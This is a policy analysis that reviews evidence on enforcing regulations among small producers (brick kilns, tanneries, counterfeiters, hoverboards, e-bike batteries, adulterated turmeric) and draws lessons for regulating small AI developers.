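*Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection* (Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang, 2024) tested a version of this idea with a district of Lima, Peru, on 13,432 taxpayers who had missed a property tax payment. For a randomly chosen control group, the district followed its usual practice of contacting everyone at once and later seizing money from some of those who still hadn't paid. In the other group, it gave the 400 highest-ranked debtors a deadline, on average six weeks away, and threatened to seize the money if they missed it. As people paid, others moved up to take their place.

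The district carried out almost the same number of seizures in both groups, 533 and 531. Over five months it collected 9.2% more tax from the group with the ranking, or 7.5% more by an estimate less sensitive to a few large payments. This is a useful gain without extra seizures, but it is far from the complete success that the simplest theory predicts, partly because people took time to respond. The district also knew who everyone was, what they owed and how to reach their bank accounts, and an agency would need to know who the AI developers are before it could rank them.

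### Why small firms obey rules, or don't

If firms cared only about money, many more of them would break rules than seem to. Nyborg and Telle describe the "Harrington paradox", named after a researcher who noted in 1988 that most American firms were thought to obey environmental rules most of the time, although audits were rare and fines were even rarer. Kapon and colleagues cite an experiment in Uruguay in which reminding small and medium-sized firms of existing tax penalties had a large effect compared with changing the chance of an audit. *SME communications research* (2016), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found that many small firms saw the agency as remote and that it was often not their main reason for complying.

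Kitching and Smallbone (2010), in *Literature Review for the SME Capability to Manage Regulation Project*, found several other reasons for complying in earlier studies, including professional standards, concern for reputation and a protective attitude towards employees. Large customers can also tell small suppliers about a rule and press them to follow it. For example, a hospital group might refuse to buy a medical-notes app without proof of testing, and the lost business could exceed any fine the developer would face. Customers who want the forbidden function won't apply this pressure.

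These motives can also weaken as violations spread. Nyborg and Telle point out that the press may give a lot of attention to one polluter but little to each of a hundred, which makes prosecution less shameful. Firms also act on what they believe about other firms, even when they are wrong. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, stresses that people respond to the risk of punishment as they perceive it. In *Perceived regulatory compliance in micro firms*, a study of very small English accommodation businesses, owners thought that their competitors' compliance was very low. If AI developers believe the same of their rivals, an agency with only 1,000 violators could lose control as though it had 3,000. Publishing accurate compliance figures might then be a cheap way to keep control, as long as they show high compliance.

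Many owners of small firms never consider the penalty for breaking a rule because they don't know they are breaking it. *Managerial Hubris, Trade-Associations, and Regulatory Knowledge in Micro-Firms* (Betton, Branston and Tomlinson, 2019) studied accommodation businesses with fewer than ten employees. The researchers questioned more than 700 firms about health and safety, fire, discrimination and employment rules, and found that owners knew less than they thought, according to the University of Bath's *Regulation reality gap for small businesses bodes ill for Brexit*. Members of trade associations knew no more than other owners, although The Conversation's *Why small businesses really do struggle to understand red tape* reports that membership made them think they did.

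Compliance also tends to cost small firms more for their size. Someone has to find the rule, read it and fill in the forms, whether the firm has five employees or five hundred. Kitching and Smallbone cite a review that put compliance costs about 35% higher in firms with fewer than 20 employees than in firms with 500, though the review found no consensus on the exact figure. A study for HSE found that the size at which costs become disproportionate varies from one rule to another. The difference can be much larger for software. A $40,000 test costs $400 per customer for an app with 100 customers, but $0.04 per customer for an app with a million.

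Where competition is intense, compliance costs can push firms into breaking the law. Most small British firms coped with the minimum wage introduced in 1999 without much disruption, according to Kitching and Smallbone. But in clothing manufacture and restaurants, where many firms were struggling to survive, researchers found some that paid less than the law required. Some workers accepted this because they had no other job to go to.

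Small firms can also disappear before a case is over. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) separates the firm that cannot pay from the firm that nobody can catch, which earlier writers had often treated as the same problem. Compulsory insurance may help with a firm that can't pay, but a fine or a prison sentence is useless against someone the agency can't find. In the worked example, suppose a third of the firms the agency pursues close or change their names before they pay. Its 500 cases produce about 333 penalties, and the tipping point falls from 1,875 violators to 1,250. The agency also has to teach the rules to each new firm that arrives.

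Most of this evidence comes from established businesses and concerns tax, wages and workplace safety. It probably applies better to a small company that sells software to clinics than to a hobbyist who uploads models under a false name and may have no customers to lose or professional body to answer to. Some of the evidence is also self-reported by owners. Kitching and Smallbone describe a study in which follow-up interviews suggested that some owners had exaggerated their commitment to safety in earlier telephone interviews.

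### People who want the harm

In the worked example, firms break the rule only to save the cost of following it. Someone who runs a fraud, or who sells a model because it will help with one, also gains from the violation itself. If that gain is b, the condition becomes

p × (the smaller of f and a) ≥ c + b.

A person who saves $40,000 in compliance costs and gains another $120,000 by breaking a rule would come out ahead even if they were sure to pay a $150,000 penalty. Hiring more inspectors would not deter this person, though the threat of prison might. A person who wants to hurt others for non-financial reasons may not respond to any penalty.

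The model can reach its good outcome, in which no firm violates, only because all its firms are identical. If 50 of the 5,000 developers are determined to violate, they take up 50 of the agency's 500 cases each year, and the agency can still deter the other developers. That may be enough for fraud, but not for harms where a single failure is a catastrophe. Developers in the model also cannot leave, whereas a real one could move to a country without the rule and keep serving the same customers over the internet.

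## What happened when clusters of small manufacturers were regulated?

Small manufacturers have been hard to regulate, even though they should be easier to regulate than software developers, since a brick kiln can't move abroad and keep serving the same customers. Many work in informal clusters, groups of small, often unlicensed producers who make the same goods close together, and the authorities may not know most of them exist. *Modernizing Artisanal Brick Kilns* reports that officials in Cusco, Peru, told a programme for cleaner kilns that the area had three to five kilns. The programme's staff went door to door and found nearly 300.

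Shutting down violators often achieves little. Bangladesh restricts brickmaking near schools and other populated places, but kilns closed for breaking these rules can reopen within months, according to *Training brick manufacturers to reduce emissions in Bangladesh*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. The government has also promoted modern kilns for three decades, but they still make up less than 2% of the country's kilns.

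### Teaching brickmakers to burn less coal

*Reducing Emissions and Air Pollution from the Informal Sector* (Brooks, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) tested an approach that needed no inspectors. About four-fifths of Bangladesh's brick kilns are zigzag kilns, in which hot air winds through the stacked bricks. They are fairly efficient when run properly, but most owners ran them badly and didn't know that better methods would pay. The researchers taught owners and workers to stack the bricks so that air flowed more freely, and to have one worker feed in coal continuously instead of in large batches. They also taught three smaller changes, and none of the five required new capital investment.

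The trial covered 276 kilns in the 2022–23 season. The researchers randomly chose which owners to train and left 92 kilns as a comparison group. Teams of engineers then spent about 30 hours at each kiln, measuring the coal it burned and grading its bricks. About 65% of the trained kilns adopted the two main practices. 20% of the comparison kilns did too, after their owners sent people to the trained kilns to learn the practices.

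The published version, *Reducing emissions and air pollution from informal brick kilns*, reports a 10.5% fall in energy use. This is an average over all the kilns that were offered training, including the third that never changed their practices. Training raised the share of kilns that changed their practices by about 45 percentage points, so the kilns that changed because of it cut their energy use by roughly 23% (10.5 ÷ 0.45). The study's estimate of the social benefits is 65 times the cost.

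Owners changed their methods because it made them money. Coal is their largest expense, and the training cut fuel costs per brick by nearly a tenth on average while raising the share of top-grade bricks. Owners who had switched during a pilot described their results at the training sessions. A year later, adoption among the trained kilns had risen to about 74%. J-PAL reports that the programme has now trained more than 1,000 kilns.

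Another part of the trial suggests that owners may not make a change when they see no profit in it. About half of the trained owners also received advice on motivating their workers with bonuses, higher wages, or better meals and housing. The researchers explained why this could be profitable and reminded owners during the season, but found no effect on the incentives owners gave. IPA's *Profit Motives, Working Conditions, and Labor Trafficking*, a summary of a companion study, attributes low investment in working conditions to perceived costs and weak outside incentives. Profit can also lead owners to break the law. When coal became expensive that season, some owners in the original sample went back to illegally burning only firewood.

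Simple counts can also mislead a regulator, as Bangladesh shows. *Impact of South Asian brick kiln emission mitigation strategies on select pollutants* reports that the number of older kilns there fell from 4,500 to 2,373 between 2009 and 2017, while the number of zigzag kilns rose from 150 to 4,247. A regulator who counted kiln types would have reported rapid progress, although most of the new kilns were wasting coal.

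### Neighbours and rivals in Ciudad Juárez

Brickmakers in Ciudad Juárez, a Mexican city on the US border, once accepted a cleaner fuel that cost more than twice as much as the old one. *Community Pressure and Clean Technology in the Informal Sector* (Blackman and Bannister, 1998) studied how this happened. The city had about 300 kilns, which burned old tyres and scrap wood. A typical kiln employed six workers and made a profit of around $100 a month.

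In the early 1990s, a coalition led by a non-profit began promoting propane to brickmakers. Gas companies lent out most of the equipment for free, and universities offered training. When residents complained about a kiln, the city sent police and fined or sometimes jailed the violators. Some brickmakers' associations linked to Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, set strict fuel rules for their members. Brickmakers who had switched also pressed their competitors to switch, so that nobody could undercut them with cheap fuel. Each brickmaker who complied therefore made it harder for the others to hold out, whereas in the deterrence model each violator makes violation safer for the next.

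By October 1993, an estimated 40–70% of the brickmakers were using propane. Then the government cut its propane subsidies. Blackman and Bannister estimate that the cost of firing with propane rose from 2.1 times that of debris in 1993 to 2.8 times by July 1995. By then almost all the brickmakers had gone back to debris. Pressure from neighbours and rivals had been enough to make many of them use propane when it cost about twice as much as debris, but not enough to keep them using it as the gap widened.

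It is less certain how much of the earlier success was due to that pressure. In 1995, Blackman and Bannister asked brickmakers to recall 1993, which gave complete records for 76 kilns. Of those who had switched, 60% belonged to a PRI-linked association, compared with 21% of the rest. But this difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for neighbourhood, so useful information may simply have spread between neighbours. When asked their main reason for switching, 25% of the adopters named outside pressure and 9% named information. This supports the pressure explanation, although people may misremember their motives after two years.

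Residents could see and smell the smoke from burning tyres, and in 1994 brick kilns accounted for a quarter of all complaints to the city's environmental authority. Blackman and Bannister point out that a mechanic who pours waste oil into a sewer is much harder to catch. *The Benefits and Costs of Informal Sector Pollution Control* found large net benefits from three of four possible strategies, so cleaning up the kilns would have been worth a good deal of public money.

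### Shared treatment plants in Tamil Nadu

In the mid-1990s, India's Supreme Court threatened to close hundreds of mostly small tanneries in Tamil Nadu's Palar valley unless they quickly began to treat their wastewater. Most of them joined with their neighbours to build shared treatment plants, which the government subsidised. Water pollution from the tanneries then fell sharply.

*CETPs and Pollution Abatement in SSIs* explains that a shared plant is cheaper per tannery than many small ones and easier to monitor. An inspector can test the water at one outlet instead of visiting every workshop. The Indian government had offered grants and cheap loans for such plants since 1990, but only a few clusters had built them. The threat of closure probably gave the tanneries a motive that the money alone had not.

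The improvement was not enough and may not have lasted. In January 2025 the Supreme Court found that tanneries in the area had caused "irreversible damage" to water and farmland, and ordered the state to compensate families and recover the cost from the polluters. Dialogue Earth's *How India’s leather industry is polluting a major river basin* reports that 449 tanneries in the basin discharge an estimated 20 million litres of wastewater a day, much of it untreated.

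Tamil Nadu now has 13 shared plants, which send readings to the authorities in real time, but the readings cover only the waste that reaches a plant. Activists told Dialogue Earth that tanneries discharge straight into the river during the monsoon, when nobody will notice, and residents described people dumping barrels of wastewater at night. The state's pollution board often sends warnings to violators, but a local environmental lawyer said the tanneries then carry on as before. Warnings work well in Nyborg and Telle's model because firms that ignore them are penalized, which seems to happen rarely in Tamil Nadu.

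### Penalties set by cluster

In 2009, India's national pollution regulator scored 88 industrial clusters from 0 to 100, based on how much they polluted, whom the pollution affected, and what the firms had already done about it. Clusters that scored 60 or more had to accept continuous monitoring and quarterly audits, and those at 70 or more faced the strictest enforcement. *Opening the Brown Box* (De Simone, Naaraayanan and Sachdeva, 2023) reports that 43 clusters scored 70 or more. Firms had to submit plans for cutting their emissions, and a firm that didn't follow its plan could lose its permit to operate.

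A cluster that scores 69 is probably much like one that scores 71, so in a later version of the study, De Simone and colleagues compared clusters on either side of the thresholds, before and after 2009. They found that air emissions in the most strictly regulated clusters fell by a third from their earlier average. Firms in regulated clusters reduced their coal use by 29% relative to the comparison clusters, bought more of their electricity from the grid, and became twice as likely to spend on pollution control.

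De Simone and colleagues also checked whether firms had moved production elsewhere. Firms in the regulated clusters were no more likely to announce new plants or to merge with other companies, and their spending on wages, materials and capital didn't change. They seem to have altered their production methods rather than relocated.

The study estimates that the regulation reduced new registrations of formal firms by 1.4%, against a baseline rate of 7%, with the strongest effect where enforcement was strictest. The chance that an existing firm introduced a new product within five years also fell by 12 percentage points. The registration figures don't distinguish workshops that never opened from those that opened without registering to avoid the rules.

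Emissions fell most in clusters that had more capable regulators, public money to help pay for cleaner equipment, and a larger proportion of small firms. The last finding is surprising because small firms are hard to deter. It is only a correlation, but it suggests that clusters of small firms can improve when money and competent inspectors are available. The gains were incomplete, as many clusters in the top band still scored 70 or more in 2013.

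### What the regulator knows

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the pollution board oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996 it has relied partly on private auditors, whom the more polluting plants must hire to measure their emissions. The plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that the auditors weren't taking all of them.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this system on 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned the auditors and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund. Independent engineers returned unannounced to check a random 20% of the readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

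Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the standard. The reform made false reports 80% less likely. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread in readings), and the dirtiest plants improved most. The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Still, the experiment gives good reason to distrust any safety test in which the party being tested chooses and pays the tester.

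Increasing the number of inspections had much less effect. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the same board to double the inspection rate at some plants, choosing the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they went to half of them less than once a year and to those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* estimates that these chosen inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. This fits the theory that an agency achieves more when it knows which sites to inspect. Yet even the inspectors' knowledge was poor, and better monitoring would have cut emissions further. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about small workshops, since J-PAL's summary of the paper lists the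 960 plants in the sample as large enterprises.

Satellites can now do part of the work that the Cusco programme did on foot. *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes a search for kilns across more than 100,000 square kilometres of India. *Eye in the Sky* (2024) reports using similar methods to identify kilns that break the rules. *Space to Policy* (2024) used free images to locate 30,638 kilns in five Indian states, sorted them by type and automatically checked them against government policies. It also found that stricter enforcement around Delhi had led kiln operators to adopt more efficient technology.

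That last result is evidence that enforcement works, but not that satellites are enough on their own. A regulator who can find every kiln still has to stop the closed ones from reopening. Satellite images can show a kiln's position and type, but not how its workers stack the bricks, which mattered so much in Bangladesh.

### Votes in exchange for non-enforcement

Sometimes the authorities know about violations and don't act on them. Tendler (2002), in *Small Firms, the Informal Sector, and the Devil's Deal*, asked officials in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco why they had left a thriving garment cluster out of a support programme. They said it would be awkward to promote firms notorious for ignoring taxes and regulations. But they didn't feel able to enforce the rules either, because the cluster's two municipalities had more than 30,000 voters. The head of the state's treasury department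 told a news magazine that the department collected less than 1% of the tax it could have collected there.

Tendler describes a "devil's deal", an unspoken bargain in which small-firm owners vote for a politician who in return spares them taxes, rules and inspections. Firms then have less reason to register or improve, and neither side can easily back out.

The deal can look like ordinary sympathy for small businesses. Tendler observes that an association of small firms may include both a rural brickmaker and a sophisticated software company, and that such different members can agree on little except wanting lower costs. The association therefore asks for exemptions, which benefit all its members at once, instead of help with the problems of one trade. Politicians also like exemptions because they benefit all the firms at once.

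Politicians can also refuse such deals. When shoemakers in Rio Grande do Sul, another Brazilian state, asked for tax relief in the late 1990s, the government instead offered to help them exhibit at a major trade fair. Their sales rose so much that the extra sales tax exceeded the cost of the help, and many of the smaller owners switched their support to the governing party. Tendler's evidence comes from interviews and a few successful cases, which show that such deals exist and can be avoided, but not how common they are.

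In several of these successes, the enforcer did not depend on the cluster for votes. A court threatened the Tamil Nadu tanneries, and a national agency ran the pollution index. Ciudad Juárez was more complicated. Associations linked to the ruling party helped enforce the fuel rules, but a rival political group, to which 18% of the surveyed brickmakers belonged, had traditionally resisted all attempts to regulate them.

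### When the buyer insists

Foreign buyers don't need local votes either, and Tendler describes three clusters that raised their standards after an importing country banned their goods. The United States stopped buying surgical instruments from Sialkot in Pakistan because of problems with the steel, El Salvador banned Nicaraguan cheese that didn't meet its hygiene rules, and Germany banned leather goods made with certain chemicals, all of which Tamil Nadu's leather cluster used. Each country had been a major customer, and in each case the producers worked together to meet the new standard and resumed exporting.

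Pillai (2000) found that Tamil Nadu's leather clusters met the German standards quickly, widely and for the long term, with help from the state. Yet tanneries there kept polluting the Palar River. One likely reason is that an importer can test leather for a forbidden chemical but can't tell from the leather where the wastewater went.

If the harm happens during production, buyers have to find the workplace and inspect it. In the 1990s, campaigners drew attention to children stitching footballs in homes around Sialkot. Manufacturers there signed an agreement with the International Labour Organization and UNICEF in 1997, and moved much of the stitching into centres where monitors could check it much more easily. Some women who could only work at home lost income as a result.

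After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, many clothing brands signed a legally binding agreement with trade unions. Independent engineers inspected their suppliers' factories, and the brands had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. But the agreement covered only the suppliers that the brands had declared. Workshops that took on subcontracted orders without a brand's knowledge could remain outside it, so some of the smallest producers faced the least pressure.

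### Which of these conditions hold for software?

Enforcement tended to work better where outsiders could see violations, producers could not easily move, many producers sold to the same buyers, or compliance saved money. Few of the successful cases had all four advantages, and small AI developers have them only in part.

A published model is in some ways easier to inspect than a kiln, because software could test the safeguards of thousands of models from anywhere, much as satellites can detect kilns. But someone who runs a modified model at home is hard to detect, like the mechanic with the waste oil, because neighbours can't see or smell what they are doing.

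Relocation is a much bigger problem for enforcing rules on AI than on factories. Even brick kilns reopen after the authorities close them, and a deleted model can reappear under another account within minutes. De Simone and colleagues found no sign that Indian manufacturers had moved their production, but a factory costs far more to move than a few files and a rented server.

Many AI developers share a base model, much as the tanneries shared a river. They could also share a testing service, which would spread the cost as the treatment plants did and give an inspector one place to check. But the service would have the same gap as the plants, since it could only test the models that developers chose to send. It would also need to choose and pay its testers independently of the developers, or the testers might report falsely, as Gujarat's auditors did.

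Clinics and hospitals could pressure the makers of medical-notes apps in the same way that importing countries pressured manufacturers in Sialkot and Tamil Nadu, but people who give away their modified models have no buyers who could pressure them.

Some AI developers profit from following safety rules. A test that catches a medical app inventing a drug dose also makes the app easier to sell, so free training and tools might spread among such firms as the new stacking methods did among kilns. But a small developer earns nothing when its model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, and may gain downloads by removing that refusal. The Ciudad Juárez case suggests that firms will bear some cost if their rivals have to bear it too. App developers who compete for the same customers might report one another for skipping tests. Hobbyists who share free models have less reason to do so, because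 they lose little when someone else breaks the rules.

The best results among manufacturers would also be inadequate for AI harms where a single failure is catastrophic. Training reached about two-thirds of the kilns, propane reached at most 70% of the brickmakers, and India's strictest regime cut air emissions by a third. Gains of that size would still be valuable against fraud or fake nude images, where the harm accumulates case by case, as it does with smoke.

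## What has worked against counterfeit and unsafe goods?

Counterfeiters resemble small AI developers more than brickmakers do, because they can move quickly, sell across borders and start again under another name. Police and customs officers have pursued them for decades without shrinking the trade much. *Mapping Global Trade in Fakes 2025*, by the OECD and the EU's intellectual property office, estimates that fakes made up as much as $467 billion, or 2.3%, of world trade in 2021, and up to 4.7% of imports into the EU.

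The estimate starts from customs seizures. For each kind of product from each exporting economy, researchers compare how often customs officers seize fakes with how much is traded, which shows where fakes are relatively common. To convert these relative risks into dollars, they assume a maximum share of fakes for the riskiest combinations of product and economy and scale the rest to match. The result is therefore an upper limit, and it depends heavily on that assumption and on where officers choose to look. It also excludes fakes made and sold within one country.

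OECD/EUIPO's *Global Trade in Fakes* lists earlier studies that used the same method and estimated the trade in fakes at $461 billion in 2013, $509 billion in 2016 and $464 billion in 2019. The estimated share of world trade was 2.5% in 2013 and 2.3% in 2021, but the method is too rough to establish such a small change.

### Why seizures have not ended the trade

As an invented example, suppose a fake handbag costs $10 to make and post, and sells for $60. If customs officers stop 1% of the parcels, the seller's cost per delivered bag rises by about ten cents. If they stop half, it rises to $20, and the business is still very profitable. A seller who ships 10,000 bags in one container could lose them all in one inspection, but a seller who posts them separately risks only a few. The European Commission counted about 4.6 billion low-value parcels entering the EU in 2024, more than 12 million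 a day, so officers can open only a tiny fraction.

Raids have a similar weakness, because a counterfeiter who loses some stock and perhaps some machines can open a new seller account for almost nothing. Counterfeiters also change their methods. SecuringIndustry's *OECD/EUIPO update fake goods trade figure to $467bn* describes "localisation", in which they ship unassembled parts or packaging and assemble the fakes closer to the buyers. An officer who opens a box of plain shoes may find nothing illegal if the logos are shipped separately.

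Brand owners can prevent some counterfeit sales themselves. When the Chinese government cut back its enforcement against counterfeit shoes in 1995, companies that had good relations with the government kept more protection than those that didn't. *Impacts of Entry by Counterfeiters* (Qian, 2008) compared the two groups using data from 1993 to 2004. The less protected brands improved their products, took control of more of their distribution and pursued counterfeiters at their own expense. In later work on the same companies, Qian found that these measures reduced counterfeit sales and worked better in combination than alone.

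The shoe companies paid for all this because fakes were taking their customers. But *Counterfeiters* (Qian, 2011) found that fakes can advertise a brand as well as replace its sales, so this motive varies. An upstream AI developer might similarly pursue someone who sells a bad copy of its model under its name. It has much less reason to pursue a small actor who removes the safeguards, renames the model and harms a third party.

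### Shenzhen's phone makers

In the 2000s, thousands of small firms around Shenzhen, China, most with a few dozen employees, began making cheap mobile phones known as *shanzhai*, or "bandit", phones. Some were counterfeits of famous brands, but many had their own brand or none. *Shanzhai ("Bandit") Mobile Phone Companies* (Hoyt, Lee and colleagues, 2010) estimates that these firms made about 150 million phones in 2008, a fifth of China's output and about a tenth of the world market.

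None of these small firms could have designed a phone's electronics from scratch. According to the technology writer Sramana Mitra, they bought the design from MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company, in a package that included chips, basic software, applications and help with putting them together. Cambridge University's Institute for Manufacturing explains that a single chip now provided most of the functions of the big manufacturers' phones, so a small firm no longer needed costly research. It could sell its own phone for less than half the price of an established brand. A base model gives similar help to a small firm that wants to build an AI product.

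In 2007, the Chinese government stopped requiring phone makers to hold a licence. India, which imported millions of the phones, tried to control them through its mobile networks. Every phone is supposed to carry a 15-digit identity number, called an IMEI, which the network can read when someone makes a call. Many of the cheapest phones had no number or a row of zeros, and the Indian government feared that militants would use them because the police couldn't trace calls to a particular handset.

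India made network operators responsible for blocking phones with no IMEI number. Computerwoche's *India's Department of Telecom Gets Tough on IMEI Issue* (2009) reports that the operators ignored the first deadline, in January 2009, and the government extended it to April. The operators argued that most owners couldn't afford another phone. The block took effect on 30 November. According to a government answer in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, the networks rejected calls from these phones, and the country also banned their import. The Register's *Millions of mobiles blocked by Indian authorities* (2009) put the number of phones cut off at about 25 million.

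The block detected violations very well because the network checked every phone automatically, and a blocked phone couldn't make calls, which gave owners a reason to comply. But the rule required only that a phone have a number, which was easy to get. The Next Web's *Tomorrow, 25 Million Mobile Phones Will Die in India* (2009) reports that owners could have one added by software at outlets set up by the operators' association. Most Chinese phones in India already had a number, according to the Deccan Herald, so the block didn't affect them. G'Five, one of the Shenzhen brands that sold well in India, was among the world's ten largest phone makers by 2010.

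A phone's identification number can also be false. In 2020, police in Meerut, India, found that more than 13,000 phones shared a single IMEI. India's rule probably made phones easier to trace, as intended, but it did not reduce the supply of unbranded phones or make them safer.

The Indian method is hard to copy for AI for two reasons. First, a phone has to connect to one of a few networks, whereas a downloaded model can run offline. Second, every new phone needs another chip from MediaTek or a rival, so a chip maker could in principle stop supplying a firm that broke the rules, but an upstream AI developer that has published its model's weights can withhold only its next model.

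### Scooters that caught fire

Shenzhen's factories also made many of the hoverboards (self-balancing scooters) that were a popular Christmas present in 2015. Some had lithium-ion batteries that overheated. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) received 52 reports of hoverboard fires in the eleven weeks to mid-February 2016, according to In Compliance's *CPSC Issues Notice on Hoverboards*. The fires destroyed two homes and caused over $2 million of damage.

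No safety standard for hoverboards existed until that winter, when UL, an American testing and standards organisation, published UL 2272, which covered their electrical systems. Within weeks, CPSC's acting head of compliance, Howell (2016), wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers, urging them to make sure their hoverboards complied. The standard was voluntary, but officials could seize non-compliant hoverboards at the border and seek recalls of those already sold, as Product Safety Letter's *CPSC Tells Hoverboard Companies to Comply with UL Outline* (2016) explains.

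In July 2016, ten firms recalled about 501,000 hoverboards, according to CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016). A recall helps only if the seller still exists. CPSC's *Hoverboard LLC Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards* (2016) covers about 70,000 scooters, with 27 reports of overheating, and now lists no remedy because the firm has gone out of business. Customers of the online shop Overstock were better off because it outlasted the hoverboard craze. It ran its own recall of about 4,300 scooters and offered full refunds, according to CPSC's *Overstock Recalls Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards* (2016).

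The fires continued, and in March 2017 two children died after a house fire in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Local officials blamed a charging hoverboard that didn't meet the standard. Kaye (2018), Howell's successor, cited the case in a new letter and wrote that complying with the standard significantly reduces the risk of deaths and injuries. That is plausible on engineering grounds, but the number of hoverboards in use also changed after 2016, so fire counts alone couldn't show how much the standard helped.

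### E-bike batteries in New York

New York City had a similar problem on a larger scale, because delivery workers there depend on e-bikes and charge the batteries several times a day. Battery fires rose from 30 in 2019 to 268 in 2023, according to the local news site THE CITY. In September 2023 the city banned the sale of e-bikes, scooters and batteries that an accredited laboratory had not certified to UL's standards.

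The law made shops responsible, and inspectors visited the shops to find violations. The fire department's battery task force inspected 585 e-bike shops in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023, and issued 426 summonses and 32 criminal summonses, as Peteley reported for the Staten Island Advance. The department also ran a $1 million advertising campaign that urged people to buy certified batteries and keep them away from exits.

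At first the results looked very good. Deaths fell from 18 in 2023 to six in 2024 and one in 2025 (Khalifeh, 2026, *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze*). The total number of fires hardly changed, but fewer happened inside buildings. The fire department's Daniel Flynn testified that by September 2024 there had been 97 fires inside buildings that year, down from 134 by the same date in 2023, and that injuries had fallen from 109 to 68 (citymeetings.nyc, 2024, *Impact of FDNY's efforts on lithium-ion battery fire incidents*).

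Battery fires then rose sharply in 2026. Flynn said in a November interview that the city had had 423, up from 256 by the same point in 2025, and that nine people had died (Hanssen, Webb and Shwe, 2026, *FDNY grapples with lithium-ion danger, EMS shortages and a building collapse*). The true death toll is probably higher, because the deaths reported in BKReader's *NYC Council Seeks Answers as Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Increase* add up to 15: five by mid-October, four in a Bronx fire at the end of the month, and six in a Brooklyn fire on 5 November that investigators also traced to a battery.

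Two fires account for ten of those deaths, so deaths are a noisy measure of whether the rules work. Most of the increase in fires was outdoors, while fires inside buildings rose only from 149 to 161. Lebowitz (2026) reports in *Everyone Should Be Furious* that 87 battery fires had started in garbage trucks by October. Industry experts told Lebowitz that many old batteries are now failing at once and that people don't know how to dispose of them. Flynn attributes part of the rise to better reporting.

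A ban on sales does nothing about batteries that people already own. The city started a trade-in scheme for old ones but ended it after a year, according to The Riverdale Press' *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety* (2026). A rule on new AI models would have the same gap, since people could keep using every model they had already downloaded, and models don't wear out as batteries do.

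Shops were also still breaking the rule three years after the ban. Khalifeh reports that another city agency inspected more than 200 shops in August and September 2026 and issued over 130 violations, some for uncertified products and some for failing to display safety information. City officials now want Congress to keep dangerous batteries out of the country, which would let officers check batteries at the ports before they reach hundreds of shops.

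### Lead in Bangladesh's turmeric

For decades, traders in Bangladesh coloured turmeric with lead chromate, a toxic yellow pigment used in paint. Undark's *The Vice of Spice* traces the practice to a 1988 flood that darkened the crop. Bright roots sold for more, and one trader recalled that some wholesalers wouldn't buy turmeric without the chemical. The harm was hard to notice because lead damages children's brains slowly and nobody can taste it. Scientists identified turmeric as the source only after they noticed high lead levels in pregnant women in rural areas with no obvious source of lead. They then matched the chemical signature of the lead in the women's blood to turmeric.

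In 2019 the researchers took their findings to the national food safety authority, whose head decided to act. News outlets covered the danger, researchers met traders and processors, and officials distributed about 50,000 flyers warning that selling adulterated turmeric was a crime. Then the authority raided the country's largest wholesale spice market. Its inspectors used an X-ray fluorescence analyser, which detects lead on the spot. They seized nearly 2,000 pounds of turmeric and fined two wholesalers a total of more than $9,000.

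*Food safety policy enforcement and associated actions reduce lead chromate adulteration* (2023) measured changes after the campaign. Before it, 47% of turmeric samples from the market contained detectable lead. That share fell to about 5% a few months after the raid, according to Undark, and to zero in 2021. The share of polishing mills with the pigment on site fell from 30% in 2017 to zero in 2021. Blood lead levels in the 15 mill workers tested had fallen by a median of 30% after 16 months.

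This is one of the best results in the history of regulating small producers, and it was cheap. *Systemic drivers of toxic food adulteration* (Forsyth, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at under $1 million and reports that the improvement lasted several years. The publicity, the warnings and the raid came at almost the same time and reached the whole country, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. But together they probably caused the fall from 47% to zero in two years, since the adulteration had gone on for decades before them.

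Eastern India is a rough comparison. Forsyth and colleagues tested 503 samples from 34 cities there between 2021 and 2023 and found that 30% exceeded India's legal limit for lead, which is less strict than Bangladesh's. Adding lead chromate is illegal in India too, but the people in the trade they interviewed were not worried about punishment. Food inspectors covered thousands of businesses and prioritized dirty restaurants and spoiled food, which customers complain about. They visited markets and grinding mills but not the workshops that polish the roots, where most of the pigment is added. Laboratory tests were expensive and took nearly two weeks.

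The Bangladeshi traders were easier to deter than most small firms for several reasons. Much of the turmeric passed through one market, the test took moments, and losing a warehouse of stock would hurt a wholesaler. Traders had also adulterated their turmeric largely to keep up with one another. Once buyers stopped expecting such a bright yellow, honest traders no longer lost sales, so the market could settle at the good outcome in the deterrence model without constant raids. Many traders were glad to stop, including one who had been feeding the adulterated turmeric to his own family.

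Even so, the former head of the food safety authority told Undark that one conviction isn't enough, and that she had seen offenders reoffend after being punished. The authority planned to give the analysers to local officials across the country.

### What a mark does, and what checking it does

A certification mark, such as UL's, shows that a laboratory has tested a product's design against a standard. It helps buyers who want a safe scooter but can't examine the battery. It also helps careful manufacturers charge more than careless ones, and gives small firms a definite target to meet. Inspectors can check for a label in seconds, which is much faster than fire-testing a battery in a laboratory.

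None of this stops a manufacturer from printing a false label. Genuine UL 2272 scooters carry a holographic label to make copying harder, and CPSC advises buyers to look for it and to be suspicious of very low prices. The agency adds that even a compliant hoverboard can catch fire. The CE mark that most electrical goods need in the EU is weaker evidence, since for many products the manufacturer declares that they comply and no outside laboratory tests them.

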